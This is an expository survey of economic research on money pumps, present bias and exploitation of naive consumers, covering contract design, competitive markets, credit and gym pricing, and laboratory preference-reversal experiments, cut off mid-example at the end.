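If firms don't know how present-biased their customers are, they offer a menu in which every contract except the one for the least biased customers includes too little saving, no matter how long the contracts last. Less biased customers value saving more, so cutting it discourages them from taking contracts meant for more biased customers.

An efficient contract can still harm the customer. When the firm sets the terms, a naive customer does worse by his long-run preferences than he would without a contract, and he does no better if the firm can't tell that he is naive. The firm earns more from him than it would from someone with no present bias.

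### When the seller predicts the customer better than he does

In Gottlieb and Zhang's example, the firm holds the important private information. The customer has full access to his own feelings, but the firm can better predict what he will do.

Under the equal-information condition, an agent's loss may show only that he made a bad forecast. Zollman and Dorst suggest a more careful version, which compares the evidence available to each side instead of what each happens to know. If a woman is looking at a coin that has landed heads but hasn't noticed how it landed, the bookmaker may fairly look too. Zollman and Dorst would also give both sides the same limits on reasoning, because losing to someone with far more computing power proves little. By this standard, a customer is to blame for his loss if he has abandoned every savings plan he ever made, but has a better excuse if his behaviour could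 be predicted only from the records of a million other customers.

Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar modelled an outsider with such records in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025). A platform offers products to a user who learns only slowly how good they are. Some poor products look better than they are for a time, and the platform can identify them from its data. If the false appeal wears off quickly, the platform does best to recommend good products, and its knowledge helps the user. If the false appeal lasts a long time, the platform can profit by recommending poor products that look good, and the user is worse off than if the platform knew less. A larger range of products makes this worse, because it gives the platform more such products to choose from. The user's tastes never change in this model, and keeping them secret wouldn't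 help, because the platform profits by predicting the user's mistakes.

An agent can sometimes learn about itself from the offers it receives. In Gottlieb and Zhang's example, the firm promises up to 2.15 units to a customer whose whole income is 1, which it can afford only if it expects him to choose the other option. The customer signs because he thinks the firm is wrong about him. If he trusted the firm's judgement, he would conclude that he was probably going to change his mind, much as Milgrom and Stokey's traders treat each other's eagerness to trade as a warning.

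### Groups whose members hold different information

The customer and the firm both expect to gain because they disagree about what he will do, and neither changes their mind when the other agrees to the contract. An outsider can profit from the same sort of disagreement within a group. Hellman and Pintér (2024) show exactly when this is possible in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*. It depends on whether the members have a common prior, a single set of starting probabilities from which each could have reached their present opinions by updating on what they have learned.

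One of their examples can be illustrated with cards. Someone draws a card numbered from 1 to 4. Ann learns whether it is from the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4, and thinks both cards in that pair are equally likely. Bob learns whether it is from the pair 1 and 4 or the pair 2 and 3. If it is from 1 and 4, he thinks both are equally likely, but if it is from 2 and 3, he is certain that it is card 2. No common prior fits these opinions. Ann's require cards 1 and 2 to be equally likely, and cards 3 and 4 as well. Bob's require cards 1 and 4 to be equally likely and card 3 to be impossible. Together, these requirements would give all four cards a probability of zero.

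A dealer offers them this bet with each other and charges each of them 40 cents for arranging it.

| Card | Ann | Bob | Dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$2 | −$2 | +$0.80 |
| 2 | −$1 | +$1 | +$0.80 |
| 3 | +$4 | −$4 | +$0.80 |
| 4 | −$3 | +$3 | +$0.80 |

Before the fee, Ann expects to gain 50 cents whatever she learns about the card. Bob expects to gain 50 cents in one case and a dollar in the other. So both accept, and together they are certain to lose 80 cents. The dealer has to know how they form their opinions, but he does not need to know anything about the card.

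If Bob thought cards 2 and 3 equally likely, a common prior of one quarter for each card would fit everyone's opinions, and there would be no bet from which Ann and Bob both expected to gain whatever they learned. Such a bet would give each of them a positive average gain under the common prior. But whatever one wins, the other loses, so their average gains must add up to zero.

Hellman and Pintér proved that this holds generally when the number of possibilities is finite. If a group has no common prior, there is some bet among its members that each expects to gain from, whatever they learn. An outsider can then expect to profit from the group, whatever he believes about the facts. If the group does have a common prior, an outsider who shares it cannot. A group has a common prior if its members' present opinions could have come from the same starting probabilities, even if they didn't.

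In *Bets on Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2011), private information seems at first to make a group exploitable. Three people share their money and want only to increase the total, and each can bet for the group. A separate coin toss decides whether each person's hat is black or white. In the dark, they all think there is a three in four chance that the hats are not all the same colour. A bookmaker sells them a ticket for $3 that pays $4 if the hats are not all the same colour. When the lights go on, each person sees the other two hats but not their own. At least one person must see two matching hats, and that person now thinks the chance that the ticket pays is one half. The bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for $2. If anyone sells, the group is certain to lose $1, even though its members began with the same probabilities and reasoned correctly from what they saw.

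The bookmaker can't count on anyone selling. Suppose Alice sees two matching hats and expects the others to offer to sell whenever they see matching hats. If her hat matches too, the others will offer to sell even if she stays silent. If hers is different, only she would sell, and the sale would cost the group $2. So if she stays silent, the group gains $2 in the first case and loses nothing in the second, an average gain of $1. If she offers to sell, the group's average gain is zero. If she instead expects the others to stay silent, the group still gains nothing on average from her selling, so she has no reason to offer.

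The price of $2 is fair by Alice's own probabilities, but it doesn't reflect what her decision to sell would mean when others might sell too. Thinking about what others might do doesn't protect the husband and wife who bet separately on rain. Only the husband can accept the bookmaker's second offer, so he has no reason to wonder whether someone else will.

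## Whether competition between sellers protects customers whose preferences change

Naif lost a third of a unit to exploiters who each made a take-it-or-leave-it offer and had no rivals. Laibson illustrates why rivals matter with a woman who would pay $10 million for an apple because she mistakenly believes that eating one will save her life. If many growers sell apples to everyone at the same price, her mistake costs her nothing. But if she thinks that only one farm's apples will save her, and the farmer knows this, he can charge her almost $10 million.

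Similarly, the price a customer pays to undo yesterday's trade depends on whether the seller can set a price just for her.

### Three days of trading at market prices

Suppose several traders compete for Naif's business, and each values a unit the same whatever its date. They will outbid one another until they all offer to trade units one for one between any two days, and none makes a profit.

Naif again starts with (3, 2, 1). On day 1, Naif most prefers to consume half of the six units that day and a quarter on each of the other days, so Naif trades to (3, 1.5, 1.5). On day 2, three units remain and Naif now values consumption that day twice as much as on day 3, so Naif trades back to (3, 2, 1), having lost nothing.

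Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved in *Safety in Markets* that no consumer in a competitive market makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with, whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. Selden and Wei (2015) set out the assumptions behind this result in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*.

- Preferences are time-separable. On any given day, the consumer's utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each day's consumption, so what she ate yesterday doesn't affect what she wants today.
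- More consumption on any day is always better, but each extra unit adds less than the one before.
- The consumer knows all present and future prices, cannot influence them, and is right that they won't change.

The main idea of the proof is that trading at market prices cannot change the value of what someone owns. If the prices are p₁, p₂ and p₃, every trade leaves

p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃

the same, however many trades she makes and however unwise they are. A consumer who ended up with less on one day and no more on any other would own something worth less than what she started with. Trading can't have caused that, so she must have thrown something away. But she would rather eat any spare wealth than throw it away, and with time-separable preferences, eating it today doesn't affect what she will want tomorrow.

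Laibson and Yariv also built an example, which Selden and Wei recount, of a consumer who does have a reason to throw something away. On day 1 she cares only about day 3's consumption. On day 2 she maximises

ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂,

where α is between 0 and 1. This is not time-separable, because the more she has eaten on day 1, the less she values day 3's consumption.

Suppose α is one half, every price is 1, and she owns one unit of day 3 consumption. On day 2 she would trade all of it for immediate consumption. Eating part of it on day 1 wouldn't help, because she would still leave nothing for day 3. But if she gives away half on day 1, she will be poor enough on day 2 to keep the other half for day 3. By her day 1 standards, half a unit on day 3 is better than none, so she gives half away.

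### When prices move or trades cost something

The assumption about prices is hard to satisfy if everyone is naive. Selden and Wei show that the price of day 3's consumption can then change unexpectedly between days 1 and 2.

Suppose a market consists of thousands of Naifs who each own (3, 2, 1). They can trade only with each other, so prices adjust until none of them wants to trade. On day 1 they care equally about days 2 and 3 but have twice as much for day 2, so one unit for day 3 trades for two units for day 2. On day 2 they care only half as much about day 3 as about day 2, so the price of a unit for day 3 falls to one unit for day 2.

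A woman with a stronger present bias, who gives every later day a weight of one quarter, joins them with (60, 24, 8). On day 1 she trades four day-2 units for two day-3 units, which leaves her with (60, 20, 10). On day 2 she trades four day-3 units for four day-2 units, which leaves her with (60, 24, 6). She has lost two day-3 units in a competitive market because the price of a day-3 unit fell from two day-2 units to one between her trades.

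Gabrieli and Ghosal show that when consumers' preferences are inconsistent over time, there may be no prices that both match consumers' expectations and balance supply and demand.

Trading costs can also produce a loss. If each trade cost Naif a hundredth of a unit, trading to (3, 1.5, 1.5) and back would cost two hundredths. A sophisticated consumer would foresee the second trade and not pay for the first. In a 2004 version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson concluded that when trading is costly, money pumps are plausible only if people are wrong about their own future behaviour.

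The theorem also weakens an argument that economists use to dismiss unusual preferences. Laibson describes two forms of it: that people with such preferences will go bankrupt and stop mattering to the economy, and that such preferences must be rare because people rarely make trades that impoverish them. But in a competitive market with fixed prices and no trading costs, Naif doesn't go bankrupt or make trades that add up to a loss, so the absence of visible money pumps is weak evidence of how common Naifs are.

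### Changing tastes that look stable

Competition protects customers with time-separable preferences, and also those who meet Selden and Wei's condition of effective consistency. A customer meets this condition if, at any prices and any level of wealth, she would consume the same amounts whether she was naive or sophisticated, and one unchanging utility function would have led her to those amounts.

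Naif meets this condition. When prices stay fixed, Naif consumes exactly as much each day as someone who always maximises

ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃.

With six units and equal prices, such a person would choose (3, 2, 1) at the start and never revise the plan. She would also spend her whole budget, so she could not end up with less on one day and no more on the others.

Effective consistency also covers some preferences that are not time-separable. In one of Selden and Wei's examples, a consumer's utility on day 1 is

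(c₁c₂)^¼ + √(c₁c₃),

so the value she places on later consumption depends on how much she consumes that day. On day 2 her tastes change. But she always spends half her wealth on day 1, whatever the later prices are and whatever she will want later. Her consumption would be the same if she predicted the change, because the prediction would not affect how much she spent on day 1.

This protection depends on market prices, since Naif's choices are effectively consistent and exploiters without rivals still made a profit.

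Outsiders can also find it hard to tell that such a consumer's preferences are changing. Yariv and Laibson reported in 2004 that, under mild conditions, a model with stable preferences can explain any pattern of demand in these markets. They added that if preferences do change, the model will predict behaviour in other markets poorly.

### An outcome that every self likes less

A consumer can avoid being pumped and still regret having access to a market. In Laibson's second example, the consumer has the same preferences but starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5). At equal prices, a naive consumer trades to (3, 1.5, 1.5) on day 1 and to (3, 2, 1) on day 2. The consumer holds six units in total throughout, so no trader has made a profit, but ends up with half a unit more on day 1 and half a unit less on day 3 than at the start.

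By day 1's standards, the original bundle was worth

ln 2.5 + ½(ln 2 + ln 1.5) ≈ 1.466,

and the final one is worth

ln 3 + ½(ln 2 + ln 1) ≈ 1.445.

The table gives the same comparison for all three days, along with the plan the consumer would choose on day 1 if it were binding.

| | Utility on day 1 | Utility on day 2 | Utility on day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep (2.5, 2, 1.5) | 1.466 | 0.896 | 0.405 |
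| Trade freely and end with (3, 2, 1) | 1.445 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Bind oneself to (3, 1.5, 1.5) | 1.504 | 0.608 | 0.405 |

On every day, the consumer would rather have kept the original bundle than end up with (3, 2, 1).

Foresight doesn't prevent this. If a sophisticated consumer refused to trade on day 1, she would have 3.5 units left on day 2 and would divide them into 2.33 and 1.17. By her day 1 standards, this outcome is worth only 1.417. She therefore prefers to consume more on day 1, and she also ends up with (3, 2, 1).

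Laibson says that a competitive market could solve the problem by selling her a binding plan, but only if she is sophisticated enough to want it. Because an irreversible contract is risky, the plan must also allow for unexpected events, and mistakes must be unlikely. No third party may help her undo it. But on day 2 she would like the binding plan even less than the result of free trade.

Competition also doesn't guarantee that such consumers will share out goods efficiently. Luttmer and Mariotti (2005), in *Efficiency and Equilibrium when Preferences are Time-Inconsistent*, studied consumers who all discount the future in the same way. They found that redistributing each day's goods could almost always make some people better off and nobody worse off, by everyone's day 1 preferences, unless on day 2 everyone would immediately spend the same fraction of an extra unit of wealth, as they would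 if they all had Naif's logarithmic utility.

### Contracts priced around a wrong forecast

Firms often sell contracts instead of single units at a market price, and a contract can include terms that matter only later. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004), in *Contract Design and Self-Control*, examined what firms offer to customers who are present-biased and only partly aware of it. Such customers overestimate how often they will use things that take effort now and bring benefits later, such as a gym, and underestimate how much they will use things that are pleasant now and costly later, such as a credit card. Firms therefore price each gym visit below cost and make up the difference with a membership fee. They price credit card borrowing above cost and offer attractive terms for taking the card.

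Suppose a visit costs a gym $5 to provide and is worth $3 to a customer by her long-run preferences, after subtracting the effort. She expects to go ten times a month but will actually go four times. At $5 a visit, she wouldn't go. If the gym instead charges $20 a month and nothing per visit, she expects $30 of benefit for $20 and joins. Her four visits give her only $12 of benefit, so she loses $8.

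The gym makes no profit, because her four visits cost it the whole $20. A rival can't charge a lower monthly fee without losing money. If the rival charged $5 a visit instead, she would expect to pay $50 a month, so the offer would look much worse to her.

If each visit were worth $8 to her, the same contract would leave her $12 better off. In either case, competition stops the gym from profiting from her mistake, but it doesn't stop her from buying something worth less to her than it costs to provide. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, warn that some markets may exist only because naive customers underestimate what they will pay.

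### Cheap loans with expensive delays

In *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) apply this reasoning to credit. A borrower repays a loan in two instalments. When she signs, she gives both instalments equal weight and expects to keep doing so. But when the first is due, she gives the second less weight, so she is more willing to postpone payment than she expected.

Suppose that paying an instalment of x thousand dollars lowers the borrower's utility by x²/2, that each thousand dollars she borrows raises it by 1, and that the market interest rate is zero. When the first instalment is due, she gives the utility loss from the second a weight of one half. Competing lenders offer her $3,000, which she can repay with either about $1,730 at the first date and nothing later, or $1,000 at the first date and $2,000 later.

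When she signs, she puts the cost of the quick schedule at 1.5 and of the slow one at 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so she expects to repay quickly. When the first instalment is due, the slow schedule costs her only 0.5 + ½ × 2 = 1.5, the same as the quick one. The lender can make the slow schedule very slightly better, so she chooses it and repays $3,000.

| Borrower and market | Loan | Expected repayments | Actual repayments | Expected utility | Actual utility |
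|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated, competing lenders | $2,000 | $1,000, then $1,000 | $1,000, then $1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Naive, competing lenders | $3,000 | $1,730, then nothing | $1,000, then $2,000 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Naive, single lender | $1,500 | $1,730, then nothing | $1,000, then $2,000 | 0 | −1 |

A single lender would offer the naive borrower the same repayment schedules but lend her only half as much, and make a $1,500 profit. Competing lenders give her that whole profit as a larger loan. She repays exactly what she borrowed, so they make no profit, but she borrows too much and repays too much of it late.

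The sophisticated borrower's contract, which commits her to two payments of $1,000, would also be better for the naive borrower. But when the naive borrower signs, she expects a utility of only 1 from that contract and 1.5 from the other contract. If every lender offered the committed contract, one of them could attract her by lending slightly more on the same terms and adding the option to postpone part of the first instalment for a fee. She would expect never to use the option, so she would think she was getting extra money.

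Even a very small error leads a borrower to sign the same contract as someone who expects to have no present bias. If she expects to give the second instalment a weight of 51% when the true weight is 50%, she thinks the slow schedule will cost more (1.52) than the quick one (1.5). When lenders can't tell naive borrowers from sophisticated ones, both may sign the same contract, and the sophisticated ones benefit from the profits that lenders make on the naive ones.

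Heidhues and Kőszegi propose banning large penalties for postponing small repayments. Lenders would have to charge a single interest rate for postponing any amount, so a borrower who slightly misjudged herself would only slightly misjudge the cost of the loan. They compare their proposal with restrictions the United States introduced on mortgages in 2008 and credit cards in 2009.

### Why an honest rival may not win customers

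A rival could explain the trap to customers, but this may not be profitable. Laibson describes a model he developed with Xavier Gabaix, in which some bank customers overlook fees they could avoid. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 a year to run. Half of its customers pay $80 a year in avoidable fees, and the other half spend $20 worth of effort avoiding them. Competing banks charge $60 for the account and break even, because they collect an average of $40 per customer in fees.

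A bank with no extra fees would have to charge $100. If it taught customers how to avoid the fees at their current bank, they would do better to stay there, since their account would then cost only $80, including the effort of avoiding the fees. The fees that careless customers pay subsidize the careful ones.

Heidhues and colleagues describe a case in which sellers keep a profit. Suppose an account costs $100 to run and naive customers later pay $150 in unexpected charges. Competition would normally lead banks to pay customers $50 to join. But people who had no use for an account would then sign up, take the money and avoid the charges. If they would make up more than a third of new customers, any bank that paid people to join would lose money. The price therefore stays at zero, and banks keep $50 from each naive customer.

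Hotels are less likely to have this problem. Charges for extras like the minibar are small compared with the cost of a room, so competing hotels can cut room prices by the full profit on those extras and still charge more than zero.

### Buying what a lucky person bought

*Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) studies people who make a different mistake. They look at one person who has already bought a lottery, and they buy it too if that person did well. They can be exploited even if their preferences don't change, because they judge a gamble by one person's luck.

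Suppose a $4 ticket pays $10 three times in ten, and each customer looks at one earlier buyer and buys only if that person won. The ticket pays $3 on average, so the seller gains an average of $1 per ticket, and three in ten customers buy. A rival who sold the same ticket for $3.50 would attract no more of these customers, because the fraction of winners would be the same. He could attract twice as many by charging $4 and paying $5 six times in ten, which would still cost him an average of $3 per ticket. Sellers would then compete to produce more winners, without necessarily offering better value.

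Rubinstein and Spiegler showed that a market can exploit such people through speculation in an asset with no intrinsic value. Any profit some traders make must therefore come from other traders' losses. A rival selling a cheaper worthless asset would presumably struggle to attract buyers who want to copy someone's success, because nobody has yet made money on the rival's asset.

Sellers may also choose which outcomes buyers hear about. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 802 participants in which sellers could hide a lottery's odds or draw attention to rare wins. More than 80% of sellers used such methods, and buyers became willing to pay more.

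### What the reassuring models assume

Laibson and Yariv's consumers can trade again at market prices whenever they change their minds, but the gym's customer can't sell her six unused visits. If she could, the gym would have to provide all ten visits, at a cost of $50, for her $20 fee, and it would stop offering the contract.

Heidhues and Kőszegi's borrower has a similar problem because she can't deal with other lenders once she signs. If she could, she would pay $1,000 towards the quick schedule and borrow the remaining $730 elsewhere at no interest. The first lender would get back only $1,730 of its $3,000. Lenders can prevent this with a penalty for refinancing. Heidhues and Kőszegi note that even without a penalty, a borrower with more time might keep putting off the search for a better loan.

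The theorem allows people to be wrong about themselves but assumes they are right about prices. The woman who traded with the Naifs was wrong about a future price, the careless bank customers overlooked part of what they would pay, and Rubinstein and Spiegler's buyers misjudge what they are buying. Competition also can't return sellers' profits to customers if sellers can't lower the price that customers see.

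Letting people trade again also has a drawback, because they can undo commitments that they made for good reasons. Heidhues and colleagues imagine a government that permits long-term loans in a market that had only one-period loans. People with stable preferences are unaffected. Sophisticated people with present bias gain, because they can now bind themselves to a repayment plan. People who slightly overestimate their self-control lose. They borrowed fairly cautiously before, but lenders can now attract them with a quick repayment schedule that they won't follow.

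## Laboratory attempts to pump people

Rival sellers would normally stop anyone from running a money pump on a customer, but in a laboratory an experimenter can be the only trader and can require people to trade on the answers they have given. Some experimenters have taken money this way from people who chose one gamble but put a higher price on another.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

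Many of the experiments use this pair of bets or something close to it.

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that many people choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) gives their figures. In one experiment with imaginary payoffs, 42.5% of answers followed this pattern and only 3.1% followed the opposite one. With real payoffs, the figures were 32.1% and 4.8%. Lichtenstein and Slovic later got similar results from gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding but confirmed it.

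The usual name for this pattern is preference reversal, but "pricing reversal" is clearer because nothing has to change over time. A person can give both answers within minutes.

Experimenters usually ask for prices in a way that rewards honesty. A participant states the lowest price at which she would sell a bet, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise she plays the bet. Asking for more than her true minimum can only make her miss an offer she would have preferred to the bet.

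Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, but not far enough. This hardly affects the price of a safe bet, which nearly always pays its prize, but it leads people to price a long shot too high.

In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested whether people who made pricing reversals had circular preferences. They asked each person to choose between each bet and a sum of money that lay between the person's two prices. Someone with circular preferences would take the long shot over the money, the money over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot. Only 10% of the reversals they could check this way fitted that pattern. In almost two thirds, the person preferred the money to either bet, despite having priced the long shot above it.

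So most of these people are not like Alex, whose choices themselves ran in a circle, but some people do choose in circles. Braga reports four experiments in which 576 people made choices without stating prices. Of 1,856 sets of three choices, 13.9% ran in a circle in one direction and 2.9% in the other. Circles were less common when the layout made it harder to compare what the options would pay in each event.

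### A student who saw the loss coming

A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic records an interview with a college student who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot three times. The payoffs were in points instead of dollars, and he had priced the safe bet at 400 and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein talked him through a pump in which he would pay her 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet, which he preferred, and sell her the safe bet for 401 points. He would then have no bet and 149 fewer points.

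The student noticed what was happening before she had finished. He agreed that his answers were inconsistent but had trouble changing them. To make his prices match his choice, he would have had to value the long shot at less than 400 points, and he thought it was worth more. He also couldn't honestly say that he would be happier playing the long shot. AI Impacts argued that a loss leads to consistency only if the agent can find the flaw and change it, and this student could find it but not change it.

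### Pumps with real money

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, carried out such trades. Their subjects chose between the bets in each of six pairs and priced all twelve. The experimenters told one group that an experimenter could make any trade that agreed with a subject's answers, but didn't mention a money pump. If a subject chose the safe bet but priced it at $3 and the long shot at $5, the experimenter sold him the long shot for $5, exchanged it for the safe bet, and bought that back for $3. The subject lost $2 of the $7 he started with. The experimenters did this once for every reversal, then ran the whole experiment a second time.

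| | Reversals per subject, first run | Second run | Average price gap, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects who were pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Subjects who were not | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Multiplying the number of reversals by the average gap gives a loss of roughly $8 per pumped subject in the first run and $3 in the second. After being pumped once, subjects made about a third fewer reversals, compared with a ninth fewer in the other group. The price gaps shrank in both groups, so practice probably explains part of the improvement.

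The warning that the experimenter might trade doesn't seem to have helped much beforehand. In the first run, the subjects who had heard it made more reversals than the others, though smaller ones.

In these trades, the experimenter treated the lowest price at which a subject would sell as a price the subject would also pay, but people often demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Berg and colleagues also ran the experiment with a pricing method that avoided this problem, and the results were much the same.

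Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, tested the pump alone. Each of their 83 subjects saw one pair of bets, said which was better and named a fair price for each. If the answers conflicted, the experimenter ran the cycle of trades, and the subject lost the difference between the two prices. The subject then answered again about the same pair, repeating the process until the answers agreed. There were three pairs in all.

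With the first pair, 29 subjects made a reversal and went through an average of 1.7 cycles before their answers agreed. The next table separates subjects who had already lost money on an earlier pair from those who had not.

| Subjects who made a reversal | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already pumped on an earlier pair | None yet | 5 of 29 | 1 of 40 |
| Not yet pumped | 29 of 83 | 11 of 54 | 6 of 43 |

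By the third pair, people who had been pumped almost never contradicted themselves, while one in seven of the others still did.

### New preferences or safer answers

Subjects in these experiments could not refuse to trade, because their answers committed them to the trades. They could protect themselves only by changing their answers, which they could do without changing their preferences. In Chu and Chu's experiment, nobody ever played a bet, so, as Braga points out, it made no difference which bet a subject really preferred. A subject could avoid being pumped by saying that the safe bet was better and pricing it a cent higher than the other, whatever he thought of either.

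*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes experiments by Todd Cherry, Jason Shogren and others that provide better evidence that people revise their valuations. People who had lost money to a pump also became more consistent in hypothetical questions, where no one could pump them. Some of these questions were about chances of experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People changed mainly by lowering their prices for the long shots, which Lichtenstein's student couldn't bring himself to do.

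A later experiment by Cherry and Shogren produced the same effects without taking any money, by explaining money pumps with made-up examples. So people may not need to lose money to learn from a money pump. In both versions, participants also put lower prices on unlikely prizes that they later encountered on their own. Avoiding the pump didn't require this change, and it may not have been an improvement if some participants really did like long shots.

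The experimenter also saw both of a subject's answers before deciding which way to trade, an advantage few sellers have, so he could profit even from careless mistakes. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed earlier data and found that when people had a financial reason to answer truthfully, stable preferences with random errors explained their answers as well as any model could. An exploiter who had to choose his trades before seeing such errors would find it much harder to profit from them.

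Pumping also makes contradictions far more expensive than they are in ordinary experiments. Glenn Harrison estimated that in an ordinary experiment on pricing reversals, inconsistency cost people about 0.6 cents per decision, or about 12 cents if the decision was one that counted. Braga thinks the true cost was higher, because Harrison could measure only the losses that showed up as conflicts between answers. Even so, subjects in an ordinary experiment had much less reason to be careful than someone who had just lost $3 on a single pair.

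Loomes and colleagues doubt that the lesson is very informative about everyday markets. They argue that people outside the laboratory meet such obvious pumps mainly in confidence tricks, which they avoid with simple rules such as ignoring unsolicited offers. A subject who suspects the experimenter of a trick may be equally wary, which would protect his money without making his preferences any more orderly.

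### Repeated markets without a pump

If markets teach people to be consistent without anyone pumping them, pricing reversals should fade as people gain experience buying and selling. Cox and Grether (1996) seemed to find this in *The preference reversal phenomenon*. In one of their auctions, five people each named a price at which they would sell a bet. Whoever named the lowest price sold the bet for the second-lowest price, and the others played it.

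Each auction took place five times. Among people who chose the safe bet, 75% at first priced the long shot higher, but only 28% did so by the fifth auction. Among those who chose the long shot, the opposite reversal rose from 8% to 33%. The remaining reversals looked more like random error than a shared bias.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, tested another explanation for results like this, which they called shaping. People may move their own price towards the last market price rather than discover what a bet is worth to them. When the second-lowest asking price sets the market price, most sellers see a price below their own, so they ask for less next time. The long shot's price has further to fall, so pricing reversals become rarer even if nobody has learned about their own preferences. The experiment studied the gap between buying and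 selling prices, not pricing reversals, but it found that people followed market prices in this way.

The same three economists then examined pricing reversals in auctions where the market price was the middle price submitted and no longer sat at one end of the range. They put 175 students in groups of five or seven. The long shot gave a 19% chance of £18, and the safe bet an 81% chance of £4. Each auction ran six times, and at the end the students chose between the bets.

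| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average selling price minus buying price, long shot | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| Average selling price minus buying price, safe bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| Chose the safe bet, asked more for the long shot | 49 students | 42 students |
| Chose the long shot, asked more for the safe bet | 10 students | 19 students |
| Chose the safe bet, would pay more for the long shot | 39 students | 41 students |
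| Chose the long shot, would pay more for the safe bet | 10 students | 12 students |

The gap between buying and selling prices shrank considerably, but the total number of reversals didn't fall. Loomes and colleagues suggest that markets correct only some mistakes. A seller who asks too much in the hope of bargaining misses a good sale and can learn from it. A person who overvalues long shots because of how she works out prices gets no such signal, since the auction doesn't compare her price with the choice she would make.

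Larger stakes may reduce contradictions between people's choices and prices more than repetition does. In a 1994 experiment that Braga reviews, Peter Bohm offered Swedish finance students and bank employees a choice between 1,000 kronor (about $200) in three months and 1,200 kronor in fifteen. When the payments were hypothetical, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment put a higher price on the later one. Among 32 students bidding for real payments, only 15% did. The group was small, but the result suggests that an exploiter would find fewer contradictions when substantial real money was at stake.

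### Measuring present bias

To find out whether someone's preferences change over time, an experimenter has to ask the same question on two different days. Pricing reversals don't test this, because they are inconsistencies between a person's answers to two different questions on the same day.

In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) had people divide tedious tasks between two dates, first in advance and then again when the earlier date arrived. A parallel study asked about sums of money. Present bias was much stronger for work. The average estimate of β, the weight on everything that isn't immediate, was about 0.89 for work and 0.97 for money.

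Both figures are far above the weight of one half that Laibson gave Naif, which limits what an exploiter could do. Suppose a woman with a β of 0.89 must do either 10 tasks next Monday or 11 the Monday after. Today she prefers to do 10. When Monday comes, the 11 later tasks feel like 9.8, so she prefers to put the work off. An exploiter could charge her for a swap today and for another on Monday. But if postponing meant doing 12 tasks, they would feel like 10.7 on Monday, and she would keep to her plan. With money and a β of 0.97, preferences reverse only if the later sum is at most about 3% larger than the earlier one.

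The weight also affects how much an exploiter can take over Laibson's three days of trading. Naif lost between 5% and 6% of six units. If Naif had a β of 0.89 and started with the amounts that this less biased Naif would get in a competitive market, the same two trades would take only about 0.2%. The loss shrinks much faster than the bias because a less biased person moves less consumption back and forth and also gives up less on each unit moved.

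Augenblick and colleagues also offered people a commitment that made their earlier plan much more likely to be carried out. When it was free, 59% accepted, but only about a tenth would pay 25 cents for it. People with more present bias in their work decisions were more likely to want the commitment, which suggests that some of them knew about their bias.

The 59% who accepted the free commitment can't all be counted as sophisticated, because someone with no present bias expects to make the same choice on both days and loses nothing by accepting. Nor was everyone who refused to pay naive. A sophisticated person with a β of 0.89 gains only a little from commitment, and may want to stay flexible in case something comes up on the day. Still, an exploiter trying to sell sophisticated people protection from their later selves would have found few customers here, even at 25 cents. Better targets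 for a pump would be people with a strong present bias who turned down the free commitment.

These estimates may be too low for the offers a real exploiter would make. Experimenters often ask for many decisions and carry out only one, picked at random, so a person who chooses to put off work can't be sure the choice will count. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, once two days before the work began and again when it was about to start. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. An exploiter's offer normally is certain to take effect, since a customer who pays for a delay gets it at once.

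## Evidence from consumer and financial markets

Experimenters can run a money pump in a laboratory and measure how much money it extracts. In consumer and financial markets, researchers have to look for similar losses in records of purchases, contracts and trades. These records show people overpaying in several ways, but they don't show a seller leading a customer through a cycle of trades.

### A money pump calculated from grocery receipts

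*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) proposed measuring a household's inconsistency by how much an exploiter could have earned from it. An example in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) illustrates this with a household that buys two goods, here called coffee and tea. The goods' prices swap each month, and each month the household buys more of whichever costs more.

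| | Tea basket (1 coffee, 2 teas) | Coffee basket (2 coffees, 1 tea) |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1: coffee $1, tea $2 | $5, bought | $4 |
| Month 2: coffee $2, tea $1 | $4 | $5, bought |

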